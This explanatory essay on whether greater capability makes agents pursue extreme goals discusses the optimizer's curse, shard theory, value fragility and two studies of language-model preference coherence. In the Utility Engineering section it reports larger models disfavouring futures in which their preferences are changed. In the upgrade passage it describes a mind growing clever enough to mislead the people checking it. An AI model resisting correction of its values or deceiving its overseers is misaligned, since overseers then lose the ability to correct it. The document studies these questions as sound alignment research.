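These results all concern an agent that ranks plans by a fixed score and picks the highest-scoring one. According to shard theory, a person's values are not such a score. But people still rank some options, such as houses or job candidates, and the optimizer's curse then affects them even if their abilities are modest. Usually they are only disappointed, as when the house that looked best of the 40 they saw turns out to have damp.

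The optimizer's curse threatens moderation only if people judge extreme lives less accurately than balanced ones. This is plausible, because most people know what a life like their own is like and have never run an empire or lived as a hermit. If a woman compares her present life with a thousand extreme ones, she will probably overestimate some of them and choose one by mistake, even though she values balance. Limited search would protect her from that mistake. The plural-values reading could then be right that she wants a balanced life, but she would have kept it because she considered few alternatives.

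Better judgment would have the opposite effect. With her original error of 4, she is as likely to take a widget as the book when there are about 55 widgets. With half that error, there would have to be about 190,000. She could halve her error by averaging the opinions of four friends who each judge as well as she does, provided their mistakes are independent. If they have all read the same misleading biography, averaging their opinions won't help much. So searching more options could make her less moderate, but better foresight could more than offset that.

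The theorem about omitted features applies to a person only when the score she follows leaves out something she cares about. A woman whose financial plan doesn't mention her friends still has a motive to see them if she misses them. Neth thinks the theorem helps explain what is wrong with value capture. It fits John and Shelley's holiday well, because their step counts left out opera and friendship, and they lost some of both.

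People can also drop a goal when they notice it isn't working. Neth calls this "chill optimization", which means pursuing the best proxy available, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and looking for a better one. It requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving, which most people have, but that sense can be slow or mistaken. A man who neglects his health for his career may feel fine for 20 years, and when he finally feels worse, he may blame his age.

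These results therefore support the weak-optimization reading only to the extent that people choose by a fixed score, or would start to if they had more power to optimize. Someone could start choosing that way without any change in her motives. If she asked an AI adviser to rank ten thousand careers by salary and always took the first on the list, that ranking would determine how she lived, and her fondness for her friends would not affect the choice.

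## Whether a far more capable person would stay moderate

The raffle in the previous section comes from an imaginary dialogue that a defender of shard theory wrote about himself and his brother. To test the claim that strong optimization ruins whatever a mind values imperfectly, he imagined living for a very long time and gradually becoming far more intelligent, and asked what would happen to his brother if the claim were true.

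### The brother argument

His argument has five steps:

1. He wants his brother to have a good life by the brother's own standards, but his idea of that life is imperfect.
2. If strong optimization always ruined what a mind valued imperfectly, he would bring about a future that his brother deeply regretted as he grew more intelligent.
3. He would not do that. When he imagines facing the choice, he finds that he would refuse.
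4. He would also refuse any change to himself that he could see would lead there.
5. So strong optimization does not always ruin what a mind values imperfectly.

He also considered the reverse case, in which his brother became an all-powerful ruler. He expected that future to hold plenty of value for himself, though he thought it might be quite bad for other reasons.

The argument depends on him refusing harmful changes, because greater intelligence would alter the person making the choices. People do seem to judge such changes by the values they already have. Suppose someone offers to replace a woman's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that finds safe places with plenty of food, which may be what the enjoyment evolved to do. The mechanism would do that job better, but she would probably refuse because she likes the scenery.

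One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that imperfect care always ends badly, but it might still usually end badly, and care for a brother might be unusually robust. The opponent in the dialogue points out that natural selection strongly favoured people who looked after their relatives. The man replies that this is like explaining a car's speed by saying the garage would have gone out of business if it hadn't made the car fast. That explains why the car has a good engine, but not how the engine works.

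His reply is fair, because evolution shaped people's values only imperfectly but still gave them a love of relatives that survives in cities and offices. So an imperfect process can produce care that lasts in new conditions. The opponent's point still limits how far we can generalize. Selection for helping strangers was probably weaker, so we can infer less from the argument about how a far more capable person would treat them.

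The author later called his presentation somewhat confused, but published an edited version because he thought it was better than nothing. He also acknowledged that he may have passed over the difficulty a biological person might have in becoming more intelligent without changing her values.

### Caring about what someone else wants

The man wants his brother to have what the brother himself values, not a fixed picture of a good life, and this gives him a way to correct his mistakes. Suppose he thinks his brother should become a doctor, and the brother says he would rather play in a band. The man would take the remark as evidence that he had been wrong, whereas someone who cared only about having a doctor in the family would keep pushing. Greater intelligence would help the man understand what his brother told him.

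Arbital's entry on Goodhart's curse describes a version of this remedy for AI systems, in which a system treats its current goal as an estimate of what people really want and improves the estimate as it learns. But the entry adds that the system's designers might define "what people really want" slightly wrongly, and strong optimization could then exploit that mistake too.

The same could happen between brothers. If the man judges his help by whether his brother gets what he says he wants, and the man becomes extremely persuasive, the easiest way to satisfy his brother may be to talk him into wanting something simple to provide. A decent man would see this as cheating, because he also cares about how his brother comes to want things. But this concern protects his brother only from influence that the man recognizes as manipulation.

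### Predicting one's own future choices

People who think value is fragile answer everyday examples of family love by saying that humans don't optimize hard enough to cause the damage. The man responds by asking how much optimization would be too much, and nobody has given him a threshold. But without examples of very powerful people, his claim that he would not harm his brother is a prediction based on what he finds when he imagines the choice.

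He admits that it would be dangerous to rate a trillion plans for improving himself and take the one with the highest rating. The optimizer's curse would apply, and the plan might leave him worse off than doing nothing. He says he would avoid this procedure because he already knows it is bad. That is sensible, but he might find it hard to tell when to stop searching. In the 2022 experiments with reward models, more search improved the results before it made them worse. After similar early successes, he could easily take them as a reason to search further.

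What people imagine they would do is also limited evidence of what they would actually do. The high earners in the chocolate experiment predicted fairly accurately how many chocolates they would eat, but they still earned more than twice as many. They knew what they wanted and failed to act on it. Likewise, the man may be right that he would always want his brother to flourish but wrong about how he would act.

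Imagining what a person would choose is most reliable when the harm is easy to see. If he were warned that a plan would ruin his brother's life, he would surely reject it. A much more intelligent version of him would consider plans he can't picture now, and some might cause harm through a long chain of effects. He would understand those effects better than he does today, but the effects of the plans he considered would also be more complicated.

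Changes to his own mind cause a similar problem, because he can refuse only the ones whose effects he foresees. Suppose a woman repeatedly upgrades her intelligence, and each upgrade has a small, independent chance of removing her concern for her brother without warning. The table shows the chance that she still cares about him afterwards.

| Risk per upgrade | After 10 upgrades | After 100 upgrades | After 1,000 upgrades |
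|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Even someone who caught 99.9% of the possible harm would probably lose her concern for her brother over 1,000 upgrades. She might then notice the change and see no reason to reverse it. Beforehand, she could ask him to check on her after every upgrade and give him the power to undo it. That would work until she became clever enough to mislead him, so the checks would have to catch any problem before then.

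The figures assume that the risk stays the same for every upgrade. If each upgrade also made her better at predicting the effects of the next, the risk would shrink. For example, if it started at 1% and halved every time, her total risk over any number of upgrades would stay below 2%. Whether she remained the same in this respect would depend on whether her understanding of her own mind improved faster than the upgrades became harder to understand.

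### Turning motives into explicit goals

The commenter who imagined the hard-working boy on a tropical island raised a more basic objection, based on his claim that mature minds turn their motives into explicit goals. He accepted that shard theory describes most people most of the time, but he thought it described minds that had not yet matured. He developed this idea in a longer account of how values form, using the example of a person camping in a forest.

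At first, she has only a learned response. When she hears crunching noises at night in an unfamiliar place, she becomes alert and gets ready to fight, though she may not know why. Later she notices that the response once saved her from an animal, and concludes that its purpose is to stop predators from surprising her.

This makes her much more flexible. She can avoid camping beside a waterfall that would drown out other sounds, look for movement in tall grass, or teach her child to be careful. She can even apply the idea to office politics, where small signs may also warn of an attack.

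She can then treat "avoid surprise attacks", "escape from fights you can't win" and "live where food is plentiful" as clues to a more general goal, "avoid death". If she combines that with making her family happy and gathering resources for her group, she might arrive at "human prosperity is important". The commenter expects a powerful mind to continue until it has fitted all its motives into one overall goal. He doesn't think any human has finished the process.

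Making a motive explicit can help a person stay moderate. Suppose a woman who hates spiders agrees to sleep in an abandoned house to win a bet. She never pictures the house in detail, so she doesn't feel her fear of spiders until she wakes up and finds one on her. If she had told herself that she wanted to avoid spiders, she would have checked the house for them. Similarly, a woman who knows that she values her friends can check how a new job would affect them.

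The danger comes from combining motives, particularly when a person decides that one was only ever a means to another. Suppose a woman cares about both honesty and a friend's happiness, and is deciding whether to tell the friend a painful truth.

| Choice | Happiness | Honesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tell a comforting lie | 5 | −4 | 1 |

While she values both honesty and making people happy, she tells the truth. But if she reflects on why she values honesty and concludes that its point is to make people happy, she will stop weighing it separately and lie. In the commenter's more serious case, a kind person starts with motives such as not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend. She combines them into utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being, and ends up doing extreme things for good reasons.

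### Why a person might not combine her values

Defenders of shard theory doubt that a person would want to do this. One of them would bet that even philosophical people who start out with those three motives as children rarely abandon them when they become reflective adults with a moral theory. He thought most adopt a theory superficially, make nearly all their decisions as before, and would be anxious if they expected to lose their other values.

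The commenter replied that this shows only that most people don't take their theories seriously. He thought some communities do try to live by abstract conclusions and expected a superintelligence to do the same. Neither side offered data, so we don't know how often reflection makes people more extreme.

Another reply was that turning one's values into a complete ranking of possible worlds would be a strange way to serve them. A woman who values time with her family is unlikely to start by working for several years on such a ranking, which might also be wrong. If she wanted help with her plans and could copy herself, she would do better to trust an exact copy than a new mind built around a formula she had written for her values.

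The commenter also draws on arguments for consistency. Suppose a woman prefers Paris to Rome, Rome to Oslo, and Oslo to Paris. If she holds a ticket to Paris, she will pay a small fee to swap it for Oslo, another to swap Oslo for Rome, and a third to swap Rome for Paris. She ends up with her original ticket and less money. Intelligent agents therefore have a reason to remove such cycles from their preferences, and an agent whose choices are consistent enough acts as if it were maximizing a single function.

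But she can remove a cycle without becoming extreme, because a ranking that puts a balanced life first is as consistent as one that puts wealth first. Shard theory's defenders add that the arguments are about the pattern of an agent's choices and don't require the agent to have an explicit goal. One defender compared utility to a yardstick for settling trade-offs, such as between eating ice cream and making diamonds.

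The commenter later dropped the idea that a mind made of situational motives would want to combine them. He suggested instead that training pushes a mind to combine them, because a mind that directly pursued whatever training rewarded could also build any habits it needed. This explanation applies better to an AI system in training than to an adult who suddenly becomes more capable, since nobody selects her for how well she pursues one target.

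One reader of shard theory worried that a slightly stronger desire for candy could suddenly make a person favour killing everyone to get it. The theory's defenders conceded that some changes in the strength of a person's values would cause sudden shifts in her behaviour, though many others would not, and that these shifts are a key source of danger. In the oil-rig example, raising the pay gradually makes no difference until it suddenly changes the person's choice. Nobody has worked out which of these shifts to expect in a person or an AI system.

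### When the order of reflection matters

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is less confident about where reflection leads. In *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), he predicts that the first artificial minds will have no clearly separate goal that the rest of the mind serves. He expects their parts to be messily connected, and their eventual behaviour to depend on the details of how these minds resolve their internal tensions. He thinks it would take great mastery to build a mind with anything like a stable place for a goal.

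A simple case shows how much those details can matter. Suppose a woman has three motives that sometimes conflict:

- She wouldn't lie to protect her brother, so honesty beats loyalty.
- She would turn down a good job to look after him, so loyalty beats ambition.
- She would exaggerate on a job application, so ambition beats honesty.

She can live with this in ordinary life. But suppose she decides to simplify her values by comparing two motives at a time and discarding the loser. The motive she ends up with depends on which two she compares first. If she starts with honesty and loyalty, honesty wins and then loses to ambition. If she starts with loyalty and ambition, loyalty wins and then loses to honesty. If she starts with ambition and honesty, ambition wins and then loses to loyalty.

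Depending on which pair she begins with, the same rule makes her ruthlessly ambitious, rigidly honest or blindly loyal. She might begin with one pair rather than another only because of a conversation she had that morning. This is a problem for the brother argument, because she could discard her loyalty to her brother without ever considering a plan that would harm him.

She could also keep all three motives and decide how much each matters in different cases. That would remove the contradiction and leave her moderate. The result depends on whether she sees a conflict between two values as a reason to reject one of them or as a trade-off to settle.

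In *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all* (So8res, 2023), Soares predicts that a full superintelligence will have resolved many of its inconsistencies and will behave as if it had one particular goal. A reader objected that humans, the only general intelligence so far, seem to remain uncertain about their goals. That uncertainty is a reason to be moderate, since someone who isn't sure what matters most will hesitate to sacrifice everything else for it. But humans have had neither the time nor the ability to resolve all their uncertainty, so their example can't show whether a superintelligence would.

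### Are people dangerous to one another?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why any of this should apply only to machines. Human minds are also tangled, and how people resolve their tensions also depends on small details. The usual argument for fragility sets no minimum on the difference in values that could lead to disaster. If it is sound, most people may be dangerous to one another in the same way that a badly designed AI system would be to them all.

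His examples come from people who agree about almost everything. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of wonderful experiences in a simulated world. Yudkowsky uses futures like these as examples of worthless ones. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to empty it.

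Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral views to train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines follow the same route for many stops, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes. Then they split, and one ends in Richmond while another ends in Warm Springs. Moral views agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, but they diverge in circumstances far from ordinary life.

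If small differences ruin everything, a woman can't trust even her future self, who may have fallen in love or read a book that changed her slightly. Only her present self would be fit to rule. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one filled with something worthless, and that the assumptions behind the conclusion are open to question.

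The danger requires value fragility and two further claims:

- **Divergence:** people who start with slightly different motives still have different values after they have thought them through.
- **Extreme optimization:** very capable agents push what they value to the limit.

Someone can accept any one of the three and reject the others. For instance, small differences in values might be disastrous under extreme optimization, yet most people might come to agree after enough thought. Carlsmith calls such agreement a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. The agreement would help only if people did the thinking before they used their power.

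Fragility doesn't hold for every pair of values. If one agent wants at least one paperclip and another wants as many as possible, the first will be perfectly happy in a world the second controls, but the second would be disappointed in a world the first controls. Concern for others can also protect them. Suppose a woman gets 0.01 units of value from each unit of resources she spends on her own projects, and 0.05 ln y from spending y units on her brother. The next unit for him is worth 0.05/y to her, so she stops spending on him when 0.05/y = 0.01, at y = 5.

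She will spend 5 units on him whether she owns 10 or 10,000. If she cared about him half as much, she would spend 2.5. If that is enough for a good life, and she spends it on things he really wants, her imperfect concern won't ruin him. But if she became 100 times better at her own projects and no better at helping him, her spending on him would fall from 5 units to 0.05.

A far more capable person could push their goals to extremes but wouldn't necessarily do so. A woman who could find the best of a trillion ways to spend an evening might still choose a pleasant one and stop looking. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty will also behave in much the same way unless they look for unusual cases where those ideas conflict. However, some of the reasons people stop searching now, such as tiredness, would disappear.

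Carlsmith suggests that much of the problem is about power. People have never all shared the same values, and they have relied on laws and other checks to avoid finding out what any one of them would do as a dictator. He adds that a balance of power is no comfort if none of the powerful agents cares about what is good.

A reader of Carlsmith objected to the general claim that adding powerful agents with different values makes things worse. If that were true, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, since every new person has slightly different values and takes a share of the power. Yet the reader doubted that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The example shows that agents with different values can benefit one another when they trade and share a culture, but it leaves open what would happen if one of them no longer needed the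 others.

### Do artificial minds become more unified?

Researchers can't test how a person's values would change if she became a hundred times more intelligent, but they can compare language models of different sizes. Two studies have seemingly opposite results on whether more capable models are more coherent.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether AI models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they preferred. They usually asked each version of a question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two options.

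To combine the answers, they gave every outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ². The chance that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has a utility one unit higher than y and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more its preferences resemble a single ranking.

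The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled groups of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one with Paris, Rome and Oslo, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time.

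In another test relevant to the brother argument, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to dislike such a future more when the reversed preference was stronger, much as the man expects to refuse changes that would end his concern for his brother. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. They also found that ordinary training could change a small model's preferences. After about 10,000 example questions, its agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

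A consistent ranking of 500 outcomes can reflect many different values, so these results don't show that the models were moving toward one extreme goal. When the researchers varied the amount of a single good, such as years of healthy life for a particular person, a logarithmic curve often fitted the model's preferences very well, though they left cases with a poor fit out of that analysis. Agent D also valued money logarithmically, and she kept all her dinners however capable she became.

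The rankings also may not show what the models value. Models sometimes chose "A" both before and after the researchers swapped the options. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as indifference, and their formula predicted other choices much better when they did so. That supports their reading, but a model with no view on the question might also choose "A" both times. According to the study, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it might deny that preference if asked directly. If it did, its values would be less unified than the ranking suggests.

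Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at what models do when they fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should make the same mistake repeatedly, while a confused model should make different ones. To separate the two, they asked a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers are spread. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose the right answer to a question is 100:

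| Answers given | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, adapting the measure to each kind of task. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, but that doesn't fully explain the pattern, because among answers to the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the rest but much more incoherent.

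Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. They tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their bias shrank much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the correct goal before they learned to pursue it reliably.

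Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But error-incoherence is the proportion of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more consistent. If a model's squared bias falls from 20 to 2 and its variance from 20 to 8, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, although both have shrunk. The tasks also had clear goals that the training probably matched well. The researchers worry that if developers trained a model on the wrong goal, consistent errors would dominate as it became more capable.

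The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. A model might rank short descriptions of outcomes consistently and still drift from its goal during a long task. A person can likewise be sure that her friends matter more than her email and still spend most evenings answering it. Neither study tested whether a model combines many motives into one, and developers have since released much more capable models.

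Some of the wandering may also be easy to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Averaging is hard to use for actions that can't be undone, but Hägele and colleagues expect other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect. If a person's moderation depended on being too disorganized to pursue one goal for long, better error correction could end it. If she stayed disorganized, she might never sacrifice her friends for her career, but she could still lose them through a series of unrelated mistakes.
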